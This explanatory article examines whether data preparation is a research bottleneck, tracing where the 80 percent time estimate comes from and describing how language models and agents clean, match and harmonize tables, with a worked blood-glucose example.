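# Data preparation as a bottleneck in research, and how far language models remove it

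## What is data wrangling, and why is it called a bottleneck?

Data wrangling, or data preparation, is the work of getting data ready for analysis: finding the files, parsing them (reading them into a program in a usable structure), cleaning, relabelling, combining and checking. An economist who joins tax records to a census does this work before running any statistical tests, and so does a biologist who compares tumour samples from four hospitals. In *Data Engineering for Data Analytics*, Nazabal and colleagues (2020) sort the problems into structuring the data properly, improving their quality, and building the variables that a particular analysis needs. They add that this part of a data scientist's job mostly goes unnoticed.

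Language models can now do some data wrangling. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. It can rewrite a column of mixed-format dates in one format, or write a short program that converts them. An agent is a language model that repeatedly runs code and tools, reading the results before its next step. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods and calls data preparation a "critical bottleneck". Whether that is right depends on what the work consists of and what "bottleneck" means.

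### Merging two blood-test tables

Suppose a researcher wants the average fasting glucose, the level of sugar in the blood after a night without food, across the patients of two laboratories. Each laboratory sends a table. (Both tables are fictional.) Laboratory A reports glucose in milligrams per decilitre, mg/dL:

| PatID | Name | DOB | GLU | Dx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-101 | Maria Novak | 03/04/1961 | 99 | T2DM |
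| A-102 | Peter Lang | 25/11/1975 | 0 | none |
| A-103 | Ruth Adeyemi | 14/08/1958 | 162 | NIDDM |

Laboratory B reports it in millimoles per litre, mmol/L:

| subject | patient | birth_date | fasting_glucose | condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7731 | NOVAK, M. | 1961-04-03 | 5.5 | type 2 diabetes |
| 7732 | CHEN, L. | 1980-06-19 | NULL | healthy |
| 7733 | ORTIZ, J. | 1969-01-30 | 8.0 | adult-onset diabetes |

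A program that stacks the two glucose columns, skips the word NULL and uses every number as written returns an average of 54.9, but the correct average is 135 mg/dL. Doctors consider blood sugar below 70 mg/dL low, so the wrong average would make these patients, most of whom have diabetes, appear to have dangerously low levels.

*Data cleaning* means finding and correcting errors, duplicates, missing values and inconsistent formats within a dataset. Peter Lang's glucose of 0 cannot be a measurement, because a living person's glucose is never 0. Laboratory A enters 0 when it has no result. The researcher replaces both the 0 and laboratory B's NULL with a single marker for "missing". The birth date 03/04/1961 could be 3 April or 4 March, but 25/11/1975 can only be 25 November, so laboratory A evidently puts the day first, and the researcher reads the earlier date as 3 April.

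Singer, Vintilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne*, found the same problem in the hospital records of 80 patients in Romania, where a 0 meant that a result was unavailable. They also found glucose values such as 45, which they read as 4.5 mmol/L with the decimal point missing and converted to 81 mg/dL. That reading is a judgement, because a glucose of 45 mg/dL is also possible and would need urgent care.

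*Schema matching* means deciding which columns in two tables mean the same thing. DOB and birth_date are easy to match, but GLU and fasting_glucose are harder, because nothing in laboratory A's table shows whether its patients had fasted. That information belongs in the *metadata*, the description that goes with data, such as the tissue, species, treatment or instrument behind a sample. If nobody wrote it down, the researcher has to ask. Sarah Constantin's essay *the great data integration schlep* (2024), which draws on work at the data-integration company Palantir, gives a harder example, in which two columns of sensor readings are identical. Either one is a copy, which the analyst can safely delete, or two different sensors gave the same readings because a machine setting was off during that run. No program can tell which from the dataset alone, because the answer depends on how the machine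 was set.

*Harmonization* means making datasets from different sources use the same names, units, categories and definitions. For glucose, the researcher converts laboratory B's values from mmol/L to mg/dL by multiplying them by 18, so 5.5 becomes 99 and 8.0 becomes 144. The factor is 18 because a millimole of glucose weighs about 180 milligrams and a litre holds ten decilitres. The factor depends on a substance's molecular weight, so it is only 11.312 for creatinine, a lighter waste product that doctors measure to judge the kidneys (Shi, Prins and colleagues, 2021, *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records*).

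Real data sources can record the same measurement in several units or omit the unit. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD* describes an international cohort of kidney patients whose data sources used up to six units for creatinine. According to *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, units are missing or inconsistent in as many as 14 percent of laboratory records in some systems.

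The disease column needs harmonizing as well. T2DM, NIDDM, "type 2 diabetes" and "adult-onset diabetes" are four names for one disease. The researcher maps all four to a single entry in an *ontology*, a controlled list of terms with defined relations. Because the ontology also records that type 2 diabetes is a kind of diabetes, a later search for all diabetes patients will find these people. The label "none" is harder to map because it may mean that Peter Lang is healthy or that nobody entered a diagnosis.

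Hospitals similarly map the names of tests to LOINC, a standard code list in which 1988-5 stands for C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) in serum or plasma. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records*, which describes this work at German university hospitals, notes that the mapping requires familiarity with both the local data and the codes, and that only the local centres can do it adequately.

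*Entity resolution* means deciding which records in two tables refer to the same person, gene, compound or other thing. Maria Novak and "NOVAK, M." share a surname, an initial and, now that both tables write dates the same way, a date of birth. They are probably the same woman, but the second record could also belong to a twin brother called Milan. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) explains that entity resolution builds on schema matching. In this example, we need to know which columns hold birth dates before we can compare them.

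*Integration* means joining the harmonized datasets so that the researcher can analyse them as one:

| Patient | Born | Fasting glucose (mg/dL) | Disease | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Novak | 1961-04-03 | 99 | type 2 diabetes | A and B |
| Peter Lang | 1975-11-25 | missing | unclear | A |
| Ruth Adeyemi | 1958-08-14 | 162 | type 2 diabetes | A |
| L. Chen | 1980-06-19 | missing | none | B |
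| J. Ortiz | 1969-01-30 | 144 | type 2 diabetes | B |

The three known values average 135, provided that laboratory A confirms its patients had fasted.

The next step is *checking*. Two sets of three rows with one shared patient should give five rows, and they do. Every glucose value should also fall in a range that is possible for a living person. But changing or deleting values that fail a range check is risky. Shi and colleagues cleaned 52 variables from Belgian general practices by shifting misplaced decimal points towards the normal range and deleting whatever remained biologically implausible. The share of white-cell counts in the normal range rose from 34 to 98 percent, but the method pushes values towards that range by design, and it discarded nearly a tenth of the counts. Petricek (2022) warns more generally in *AI Assistants* that an automatic tool can mistake an interesting outlier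 for noise, where a person would spot the difference at once.

In a more informative check, Singer and colleagues reran their main analyses without the repaired records to see whether the conclusions depended on the repairs.

The *verification cost* is the time people spend checking data that an AI system has merged. *Curation* is the further work of checking, labeling and structuring the merged table so that others can reuse it.

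### Gene names turned into dates

Some errors in real data come from the tools researchers use to handle it. Excel converts text that looks like a date into a date without warning, so the gene names SEPT2 and MARCH1 become 2-Sep and 1-Mar. Biologists had known about the problem since 2004. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) measured how common it was. They wrote a program to screen the Excel files accompanying papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015, then checked every suspect file by hand. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel, 704 (19.6 percent) contained converted names.

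*Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) screened papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of 11,117, or 30.9 percent. The rate did not fall over that period, despite the publicity about the problem. The 30.9 percent figure is not directly comparable with the earlier rate, because the later screen covered many more journals and also caught gene names that had been converted to five-digit numbers, the form in which a spreadsheet stores dates internally. About 16 percent of a subset of the affected files had errors of this type. Removing the same proportion of the affected papers would still leave a rate of around 26 percent, so the wider choice of journals probably explains more of the gap than the better detection does.

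The HGNC, the committee that names human genes, eventually changed 27 gene symbols that Excel was converting to dates, according to *The importance of being the HGNC*. MARCH1, for example, is now MARCHF1. Advising users about their Excel settings could not solve the problem, according to *Genenames.org*, the committee's account of its work. Even after the renaming, *Gene Updater*, a paper on a repair tool, found date errors in 28 of 81 files from June 2022 that contained gene names. In October 2023, Microsoft broadly released a setting that turns off the conversion, according to MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023).

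Some of the old files cannot be repaired. MARC1 and MARCH1 both turn into 1-Mar, and if the file has no second identifier, nobody can tell which gene the row described. Ziemann and colleagues found no such identifier in 166 of the 987 affected files. The damage is clearest for people who reuse the files, because a gene that has become a date drops out of their analysis. The errors arguably rarely change the conclusions of the original paper, but Abeysooriya and colleagues see them as a symptom of a larger problem, since other spreadsheet errors also give no warning and are much harder to find.

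### Hours of work and days of delay

People who call data wrangling a bottleneck may mean either that it takes many hours or that it delays results. On hours, Petricek cites surveys that put wrangling at up to 80 percent of data engineering. Only the second meaning is strictly correct, because a bottleneck is the step that limits how fast results come out, and that may not be the step that takes the most hours.

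The step that takes the most work isn't always the one that delays the study. Suppose the researcher spends six weeks writing and testing code to clean laboratory A's table, while a committee takes four months to release laboratory B's. An agent that did the cleaning work in an afternoon would save six weeks of labour, but the researcher would still have to wait for laboratory B's table to calculate the average glucose. Now suppose everything is ready except for the word "none" in the diagnosis column, and the only person who knows what it means is on holiday for two weeks. Asking and answering the question takes five minutes, but the researcher can't finish the study until that person returns.

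Saving labour is still useful because the researcher can spend those six weeks on another study and finish more studies in a year, although no single study finishes earlier.

Practitioners disagree about where the delay lies. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman argues that analysing data takes real effort but is not the rate-limiting step for most research programmes. Biomedical projects wait 12 to 18 months for a grant, and then for ethics approvals, for volunteers, and for mice to breed and sometimes to grow old. Constantin, writing about factories and corporate research, does consider data integration a bottleneck, because nobody can fit a model until the data are in one place and in a table. But much of the delay Constantin describes comes from persuading companies and their departments to hand over the data, and Blekhman also lists data use agreements as a source of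 delay. Getting permission to see data is slow in both settings, and a program that cleans tables does not speed it up.

### The claim in three parts

The optimistic case for language models in data work is that data wrangling takes a large share of research time and that language models can take it over. On this view, automating data wrangling speeds up research and AI development more than *reasoning gains* do. Reasoning gains are improvements in a model's ability to solve hard problems, which researchers measure with tests of mathematics, science and logic.

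Any of these could fail on its own. Data preparation may take many hours, but models may still be so unreliable that checking their work takes as much time as they save. Constantin tried commercial chatbots on data cleaning in 2024 and found it quicker to write scripts by hand, but those models are long out of date. Even if a model did the work perfectly, someone would still have to show that the work was delaying results, and that the same research would have gained less from a model that reasons better. That comparison is hard to set up, because a model that reasons better is likely to be better at cleaning data as well.

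## How much research time goes into preparing data?

The best available estimate for academic scientists implies that they spend about 21 percent of their working time on collecting, preparing and analysing data combined. The figure usually given for data preparation is 80 percent, and Petricek's figure for data engineering is a version of it. Most sources for the 80 percent figure describe data scientists in companies, and the most cited survey didn't measure shares of time. Dartmouth's *Data Pipelines*, a page about the college's research computing service, makes a weaker claim without citing a source, that researchers often spend more time wrangling data than analysing it.

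### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

Tamraparni Dasu and Theodore Johnson, researchers at AT&T, gave the 80 percent figure in their 2003 book *Exploratory Data Mining and Data Cleaning*. They based it on experience rather than a survey. It also included time spent exploring the data, which many people would count as analysis.

In 2012 Sean Kandel and colleagues interviewed 35 analysts from 25 organizations in health care, retail, marketing, finance and other sectors. Such interviews can show which parts of the work people find hard, but they measure hours poorly. IT Business Edge's *The Real Life of a Data Scientist* (2014) describes the interviews and then says that data scientists spend "as much as 60 to 80 percent" of their time transforming data. The article introduces a slideshow by Trifacta, a data-wrangling software company that Kandel co-founded.

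The Research Data Alliance, an international body that promotes data sharing, reported in a 2013 survey that preparing data took 75 percent of research time. This figure comes closest to describing academic science, although the Alliance also has a reason to stress how much time badly organized data wastes. In 2014 the *New York Times*, relying on interviews and expert estimates, gave a range of 50 to 80 percent for collecting and preparing data.

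Many later citations lead back to a 2016 survey by CrowdFlower. For example, an IBM product page cites a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* post, which cites a 2017 IBM blog, which cites CrowdFlower. CrowdFlower used a large online workforce to label and clean its customers' data, so it stood to gain if employers believed their own data scientists were wasting time on this work.

CrowdFlower asked about 80 data scientists what they spent the most time doing. Sixty percent said cleaning and organizing data, and 19 percent said collecting datasets. Together these make roughly 80 percent, but they are percentages of respondents, not of working time. CrowdFlower explained in its own commentary that three in five respondents spent more time on cleaning and organizing than on anything else.

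The difference matters because the results had six categories. Someone who spent 20 percent of the week cleaning and 16 percent on each of the other five activities would have given the same answer as someone who cleaned data all week. We therefore can't work out the average share of time from the survey. With only 80 respondents, even the share of people who named cleaning has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, assuming that CrowdFlower chose them at random.

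CrowdFlower's report also repeated the newspaper's estimate of up to 80 percent. That number appeared a few lines from the survey's own figures of 60 and 19 percent, which add up to 79, so a reader could easily conclude that the survey had confirmed the estimate.

Most of the data scientists in the same CrowdFlower survey disliked cleaning data, and nearly 60 percent thought they spent too much time on it, but only 14 percent felt that their tools were holding them back. The support they most often said they lacked was more direction from managers, at 27 percent.

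### Surveys that asked other questions

Later surveys of data scientists produced lower numbers, partly because they asked about different things:

| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdFlower, 2015 | Which tasks are among the most time-consuming | 66.7% of people named cleaning and organizing |
| CrowdFlower, 2016 | Which task takes the most time | 60% of people named cleaning and organizing, 19% collecting |
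| CrowdFlower, 2017 | Which activity takes the most time | 51% of people named collecting, labelling, cleaning and organizing |
| Kaggle, 2018 | How time divides among tasks in a typical project | About 11% of time on gathering, 15% on cleaning |
| Figure Eight (CrowdFlower's new name), 2019 | How much time goes to managing, cleaning or labelling | 73.5% of technical staff spent a quarter of their time or more |
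| Anaconda, 2020 | How time divides among tasks | About 45% of time on loading and cleaning |

The 2019 result could mean an average anywhere from 18 to 80 percent. The average would be 18 percent if the 73.5 percent each spent exactly a quarter of their time on this work and everyone else spent none. It would be 80 percent if they spent all their time on it and everyone else spent just under a quarter.

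Only Kaggle and Anaconda give an average share of time spent preparing data, with totals of 26 and 45 percent respectively. Anaconda's total includes loading data, while Kaggle's includes gathering it. Neither company mainly sells data cleaning: Anaconda distributes data science software, and Kaggle runs machine-learning competitions. Entrants in those competitions usually receive a prepared dataset, so Kaggle's members may see cleaner data than most. Both companies relied on people's own estimates of how they divide their time, which are less reliable than a diary.

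The division between data preparation and analysis is partly arbitrary. An analyst who plots blood sugar by laboratory and spots a cluster of zeros has found an error and also learned something about the data. One survey might count that time as cleaning and another as analysis. If a survey counts enough of these mixed tasks as preparation, the total can reach 80 percent without any change in the work people do.

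Only some of the time spent preparing data is wasted, though people who quote the 80 percent figure often imply that all of it is. Converting glucose units teaches the researcher nothing, but finding out why Peter Lang's glucose is 0 helps the researcher read every other column in laboratory A's table. None of these surveys separates routine conversion from work that helps analysts understand their data. Even an exact figure for cleaning would therefore overstate the hours a researcher could hand to a machine without losing that understanding.

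### SciNet's estimate for scientists

Academic scientists also teach, review papers and run experiments, so a survey of data scientists is a poor guide to how they spend their time. The Stanford economist Lukas Althoff, with Cristian Alamos, built SciNet, a dataset of research tasks that covers all the sciences. They modelled it on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database, which describes each occupation as a list of tasks.

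In *Accelerating the Possible*, Althoff explained the reason for this approach to Carr using the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, but there are more of them now, because AI automates only a small part of their work. Althoff wanted to be able to ask, one task at a time, how much of scientists' work AI can automate.

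Language models wrote the dataset's list of tasks. Althoff explains in *SciNet* that the procedure starts from an existing hierarchy of fields, subfields and topics and works downwards, with a model generating statements about what researchers in each area regularly do. The dataset contains 7,262 tasks in 318 subfields, divided further into 90,583 steps, according to Park (2026) in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a Korean summary of a report that uses the dataset. Each task has an estimate of the hours researchers spend on it in a year. The dataset's builders validated it using several thousand papers and laboratory procedures from protocols.io, a website where scientists share their methods.

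The report that Park summarizes is *How scientists use Claude* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes Claude, a language model. Althoff is one of its three lead authors. The report uses an estimate from SciNet of how much time each kind of research task takes to identify the tasks scientists use Claude for more than one would expect.

According to SciNet, researchers spend 63.4 percent of their time on teaching, reviewing and other non-research duties, and the remaining 36.6 percent on research. SciNet divides the research time into eight categories. The table converts the published shares into shares of all working time. The last column applies them to a 52-hour week, the average for 347 readers of the magazine *The Scientist* in Grimwade's *A Week in a Scientist's Life*.

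| Activity | Share of research time | Share of all working time | Hours in a 52-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 10.5% | 5.4 |
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 10.1% | 5.3 |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 5.9% | 3.0 |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 2.6% | 1.4 |
| The other four categories | 20.7% | 7.6% | 3.9 |
| All research | 100% | 36.6% | 19.0 |
| Non-research duties | | 63.4% | 33.0 |

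Data gathering and data analysis together make up 56.2 percent of research time. Research makes up 36.6 percent of all working time, so the two tasks take up 20.6 percent of working time, or a little under 11 hours of a 52-hour week.

The true figure for data wrangling must be lower than this, because both categories include a lot of other work. Data analysis includes the statistics that wrangling prepares the data for. Data gathering includes collecting the data, which often means physical work, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) points out. For example, a biochemist who spends a morning preparing samples for a measuring instrument is gathering data, but the wrangling starts only once the instrument has produced a file.

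According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), physical activities take up about 40 percent of researchers' time in biology, chemistry and materials science. That is more than SciNet's figure for all research, which is 36.6 percent of an average week. Either the 40 percent refers to research time alone, or scientists in these fields spend much more of their week on research than average.

Anthropic surveyed 528 scientists, mainly AI users in the life and health sciences. According to EconoTimes, they ranked data gathering as the second most important contributor to their results, after generating ideas and hypotheses.

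An estimate for cleaning alone would be more useful than a ceiling. Anthropic had a label for data cleaning when it sorted scientists' sessions with Claude, but its report gives time shares only for the eight broad categories. The task files that Althoff released in March 2026 list each task's category and field, but not its hours. These figures therefore can't show whether ecologists spend more time cleaning data than economists do.

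### How 80 percent and 21 percent fit together

Much of the gap between the two figures arises because they are percentages of different things. Working with data is most of a company data scientist's job, but it is one part of a professor's research, which takes up little more than a third of the professor's week.

Going by SciNet's averages, a professor does 10.7 hours of data work a week. If 80 percent of that time went on preparation, preparation would take 8.6 hours, or 16 percent of a 52-hour week.

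Dartmouth's claim that researchers often spend more time wrangling data than analysing it could be true with even fewer hours of wrangling. If all the wrangling falls within SciNet's "data analysis" category and takes up just over half of it, wrangling would take longer than the analysis itself but still less than three hours, or about 5 percent of the week.

The 21 percent figure depends heavily on how much of the week goes to research, and SciNet's estimate of that share may be too low for many scientists. Grimwade's readers spent more than half of their time on experiments, writing and reading alone, although some of that writing and reading may have been for grant applications and reviews, which SciNet might not count as research. If research takes half of working time, the ceiling for data work rises from 21 to 28 percent. For someone who does nothing but research, such as a postdoctoral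 researcher with no teaching, the ceiling is 56 percent.

SciNet's hours are also estimates, since nobody timed these scientists at work. Park cautions that a language model generated most of the report's main measures. Papers and laboratory protocols can confirm that researchers perform a task, but they rarely record how long it took. A model that estimates hours has to rely on what people have written about their work, which may include the claim that 80 percent of it is data cleaning.

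The list of tasks has also changed. The version Althoff released in March 2026 had 26,371 task statements, compared with 7,262 tasks in the version Anthropic's report used. Some of the difference may come from turning narrow tasks into steps within broader ones. Regrouping tasks need not change the total hours in a category, but it shows how much the dataset depends on its builders' choices.

Anthropic's commercial interest probably doesn't explain why SciNet's figure is so much lower than the others. Anthropic sells a tool that scientists use mostly for data analysis and writing, so it has no obvious reason to understate the time spent on data work. CrowdFlower and Trifacta sold data preparation, so they had a clear reason to exaggerate it.

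Recording scientists as they work would give better evidence than asking either them or a model. According to Minnesota NLP's *How does real science actually get done?*, a University of Minnesota group is recruiting scientists to record in fields from chemistry and medicine to civil engineering. The recordings will cover work ranging from single computational tasks to projects lasting several months. The group aims to teach AI agents how research works, but the recordings could also show how many hours scientists spend cleaning a dataset before anyone analyses it.

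Estimates in money don't show how much time researchers spend preparing data either. A 2018 study for the European Commission estimated that research data that others cannot easily find, open, combine or reuse costs the European economy at least 10.2 billion euros a year. That sum includes researchers' lost time, but also other costs, such as storing redundant copies.

### A range for each kind of researcher

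The evidence supports a rough range for three groups. For the two groups of academics, the low end assumes that wrangling takes up half of the time in SciNet's data-analysis category and none of the time in data gathering, while the high end assumes four-fifths of both. Nobody has measured the actual shares, so these are assumptions about where they probably lie.

| Type of researcher | Share of working time spent preparing data | Basis |
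|---|---|---|
| Data scientist in a company | 26 to 45% | Kaggle and Anaconda surveys, including gathering or loading |
| Academic with teaching and other duties | 5 to 16% | SciNet's shares of all working time |
| Academic who only does research | 14 to 45% | SciNet's shares of research time |

Laboratory scientists probably fall near the low end of the academic ranges, because they gather so much of their data at the bench. A chemist may spend weeks making a compound and an hour tidying its measurements. Theorists who work without datasets can fall below the ranges.

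Bioinformaticians, who analyse biological data by computer, are probably closer to data scientists in companies. Many work full time on files that other people produced, which may have missing units or damaged gene names. A reasonable guess is that they spend 26 to 45 percent of their time preparing data, but that range comes from surveys of data scientists.

The share of research time spent preparing data varies too much across the social sciences to give a single range. An economist who joins tax records to a census works much like a bioinformatician. An anthropologist who spends a year in a village gathers data almost entirely by talking to people, though the interviews may later need transcribing and coding.

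Biocurators check and label data for public databases, so most of their working time counts as data preparation. They are too few to noticeably change an average across all scientists. Their work saves time for everyone who uses those databases, so an hour of curation can matter more than an hour one researcher spends cleaning a private table.

If the borrowed range is right, a tool that prepared data perfectly and needed no checking would therefore save a typical bioinformatician between one and a little over two days in a five-day week. It would save a professor with a 52-hour week between about three and nine hours.

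## How do language models clean and combine data?

Researchers can use a language model on a messy table in three ways. They can ask it about one value or one pair of records at a time, have it write a program that processes the whole table, or run it as an agent that picks its own steps and tools. Each approach addresses a weakness of earlier software, but most current systems still use that software as well.

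### What earlier software could not do

The oldest cleaning programs apply rules that people write, such as "every postcode has five digits". OpenRefine, a free program for tidying tables, also groups labels that look like variants. One of its methods ignores capitals, punctuation and word order, so it puts "Novak, Maria" and "maria novak" in the same group. When the user selects part of a table, Wrangler, which Kandel and colleagues presented in 2011, suggests operations such as splitting a column at every comma.

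When a user types "Novak" next to "Maria Novak" in Microsoft Excel, the FlashFill feature searches for a short program that turns the full name into the surname, then runs it on the rest of the column. This approach, called programming by example, spares the user from writing code.

These tools handle form well but have no access to meaning. A program that counts differing letters can't tell that NIDDM means type 2 diabetes. It will score NIDDM as much closer to IDDM, an old name for type 1 diabetes, than to "type 2 diabetes". Someone can write a rule that handles NIDDM correctly every time, but people have to think of every such case in advance.

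Shared standards would avoid the problem if everyone adopted them before collecting data, but even close colleagues often don't. *Interactive Data Harmonization with LLM Agents* (Santos, Pena and colleagues, 2025) describes two tables that the same research consortium produced on patients with endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb. One has 179 columns and the other 213, and the column names and categories differ so much that researchers must match them before combining the 343 rows.

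Researchers later wanted to compare ten tables covering more types of cancer, so they had to map every table to the Genomic Data Commons (GDC) standard, a common vocabulary for cancer research. The standard specifies which labels to use, but someone still has to convert the existing ones.

Matching labels by their letters can produce errors, as it did in one of these conversions. An endometrial table records a tumour's grade as "FIGO grade 1", after the International Federation of Gynecology and Obstetrics. The correct GDC label is "G1". Santos and colleagues first used a standard program that splits each label into short runs of characters and selects the label with the most similar runs. "FIGO grade 1" shares almost no runs with "G1" but shares the whole word "grade" with "Low Grade", so the program selected "Low Grade". It made the same choice for FIGO grade 3, the most aggressive of the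 three grades. A language model then corrected the three labels to G1, G2 and G3.

Earlier researchers had also trained programs to match records on pairs that people had labelled. *Using ChatGPT for Entity Matching* (2023) notes that the more recent of these programs need many labelled pairs for each new task and perform poorly on products or people that were absent from those pairs.

### Asking the model about each value or pair

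The simplest way to use a language model is to turn the data into a question. Narayan, Chami and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Wrangle Your Data?*, gave one of the first demonstrations, using OpenAI's GPT-3. Their method has three steps:

1. A program writes each record out as text, with every column name followed by its value. Maria Novak's record becomes "name: Maria Novak, born: 1961-04-03".
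2. The program puts two records into a fixed question, which asks whether they describe the same thing.
3. The model answers "Yes" or "No", and the program stores the answer as a match or a non-match.

Other tasks need only a different question. To find errors, the question is whether a given value contains one. To fill in a missing value, the program writes out the rest of the row and stops at the empty column, and the model supplies the value. The researcher can also put a few solved examples before the question. These show the model what kind of answer the task requires, without retraining it.

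The scores below run from 0 to 100. For filling gaps and converting formats, they are the percentage of correct answers. For the other tasks, they are F1 scores, which are high only if the method finds most of the true matches or errors and raises few false alarms.

| Task | Dataset | Best earlier method | GPT-3 without examples | GPT-3 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching products | Walmart-Amazon | 86.8 | 60.6 | 87.0 |
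| Matching products | Amazon-Google | 75.6 | 54.3 | 63.5 |
| Finding errors | Hospital | 94.4 | 6.9 | 97.8 |
| Filling gaps | Restaurant | 77.2 | 70.9 | 88.4 |
| Converting formats | StackOverflow | 63.0 | 32.7 | 65.3 |
| Matching columns | Synthea | 38.5 | 0.5 | 45.2 |

With ten examples or fewer, GPT-3 equalled or beat the best earlier method on 11 of 14 datasets. Narayan, Chami and colleagues (2023) recall in *Data Wrangling with Foundation Models* that using GPT-3 on tables had seemed absurd, because it had learned from ordinary text and nobody had trained it for that work. But its record F1 score of 45.2 for matching columns is still too low for anyone to use the matches without checking them all.

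Supplying ten examples also takes more human work than it sounds. Narayan and colleagues spent up to an hour on each task choosing examples, and they tested their choices on a tenth of the labelled data. In tests on three product datasets, using random examples instead lowered the score by an average of 14.7 points. With a new table, someone would have to label some data before a researcher could test examples this way.

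Asking whether two products were "equivalent" instead of "the same" also changed scores by an average of 9.4 points, lowering them on two datasets and raising them on the third. These comparisons used at most 200 pairs per dataset and a model that is now several generations old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

GPT-3 did worst on records full of product jargon. For example, it failed to match "pcanywhere 11.0 host only cd-rom xp 98 nt w2k me" with "symantec pcanywhere 11.0 windows". *Using ChatGPT for Entity Matching* found that stating general matching rules could help a later model as much as solved examples did. This suits researchers who can explain what counts as a match but have no labelled pairs.

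Filling in missing values needs particular care. A model can often work out a missing city from a street address or telephone code, because those largely determine the city. But nothing in Peter Lang's record determines his fasting glucose. A model asked to fill that gap may return a plausible number, and once it is in the table, nobody can tell it from a measurement.

Large tables also make matching harder, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the tables do. Two tables of three patients each make nine pairs, and two tables of 10,000 make 100 million. Researchers therefore start with a filter that takes little compute. If they compare only patients with the same date of birth, just one of the nine pairs from laboratories A and B remains, the two Novak records. The model never receives the pairs that the filter discards, so it would have missed this match if laboratory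 B had swapped the day and month in Maria Novak's date of birth.

### Having the model write a program

When every value in a column needs the same treatment, the model has to work out that treatment only once. The researcher supplies the column names, a few sample rows and a description of the result. The model returns a program, and the computer runs it on every row. For the glucose readings from the two laboratories, the model might return this function in Python, a common programming language:

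```python
def to_mg_per_dl(value, unit):
    if value in ("", "0", "NULL"):
        return None          # missing
    number = float(value)
    if unit == "mmol/L":
        return number * 18
    return number
```

The function converts laboratory B's 5.5 to 99 and treats laboratory A's 0 as missing. The computer does the multiplication, so the result doesn't depend on the model's arithmetic. Arithmetic was a weakness of GPT-3, which could pick the unit out of a measurement after seeing a few examples but often failed to convert one unit into another. The function also gives the same answer every time, and a colleague can read its code.

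A careful colleague would notice that if a laboratory writes its zeros as "0.0", the function doesn't treat them as missing and returns a glucose of 0. An entry such as "<2.0", meaning a level too low for the instrument to measure, does less harm because the function stops with an error message, which alerts the researcher. Testing a program on unusual values is therefore more useful than testing it on typical ones.

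Another safeguard is to ask the model for several programs and compare their results. Zhou and colleagues write that Evaporate, a system that turns documents such as web pages into tables, combines the output of several functions for this reason.

Models can also write the rules that people used to write for older cleaning software. A system called LLMClean generates rules from a table, such as "the postcode determines the city", and a program then looks for rows that break them. Zhou and colleagues warn that the model learns these rules from data that already contain errors. If laboratory A had entered 0 for half its patients, the model might write a rule that accepts 0 as a normal glucose level.

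Having the model write a program also helps when records are confidential. In 2022 Narayan and colleagues pointed out that many organizations can't send sensitive data to an outside company, although the best models ran only on such companies' computers. A model needs only the column names and a few invented rows to write the glucose function, so the hospital can run the function on its own machines without showing the model any patient records.

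Code works less well when labels follow no pattern. No formula turns "NIDDM" into "type 2 diabetes", so the program needs a lookup table that lists each old label beside its new one. A person or a model has to fill it in label by label.

### Letting an agent choose the steps

Real projects usually have several of these problems. Some columns need a formula, others need a lookup table, and a few require asking the person who collected the data. An agent, which is a language model given a task and a list of tools, can use a different method for each column. It keeps choosing actions, such as running a matching program, until it marks the task as complete.

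Santos and colleagues built an agent of this kind called Harmonia. Its tools come from bdi-kit, a library of programs for matching columns and values. In their demonstration, a user wanted to convert part of one of the endometrial cancer tables to the GDC standard. The work went as follows:

1. **Loading the data.** The user named a file and 11 of its columns. The model wrote a short program to open the file and select them, and the software ran it.
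2. **Matching the columns.** The model called a tool that proposed a GDC column for each of the 11. The tool had matched "Histologic_type", the type of tumour tissue, to a GDC column called "roots". The model flagged this as a likely error and called a second tool for the ten closest alternatives. It recommended "primary_diagnosis", and the user agreed.
3. **Correcting a match.** The tool had also matched the tumour's size to a column for its depth. The model left that match alone, but the user knew the GDC standard and asked for alternatives. The agent then found a column for the tumour's largest diameter.
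4. **Matching the values.** The agent ran the character-matching program that had confused "FIGO grade 1" with "Low Grade". The model looked up the values that the GDC standard allows and corrected the three grades. It also corrected a stage II tumour that the program had labelled stage III.
5. **Writing the table.** The model put all the matches into a file, and another tool used the file to produce the finished table.

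The file from the last step is the most useful product of the session. It lists every old label beside its new one, so other researchers can inspect it, correct it and publish it with their data. They can also apply it again without the model, which avoids the risk of getting different matches in a second session.

The agent is supposed to ask a person when the answer isn't in the data. Santos and colleagues give the example of the label "NA", which could mean either "Unknown" or "Not Reported" in the GDC standard. The right choice may depend on how the hospital collected its data. Peter Lang's diagnosis of "none" is ambiguous in the same way. An agent that asked about every label would save no time, so its designers have to decide how uncertain a case must be before it asks.

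In this demonstration, the agent probably asked too few questions. It matched a column called "Country" to the GDC column for country of birth, and that match went into the final file. But "Country" could equally mean the country where the patient received hospital treatment. The two countries would usually be the same, so a quick look at the finished table wouldn't reveal a mistake.

The demonstration shows that an agent can carry out the whole sequence, but not how often it does so correctly. It covered 11 of 179 columns. Santos and colleagues give no error rate, but they say the model occasionally missed wrong matches that it had caught in other runs with the same instructions. They also warn that a table with many columns can make the conversation too long for the model to process, so that it loses earlier decisions. Newer models can process much longer conversations, but a researcher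 still needs a record of those decisions outside the conversation.

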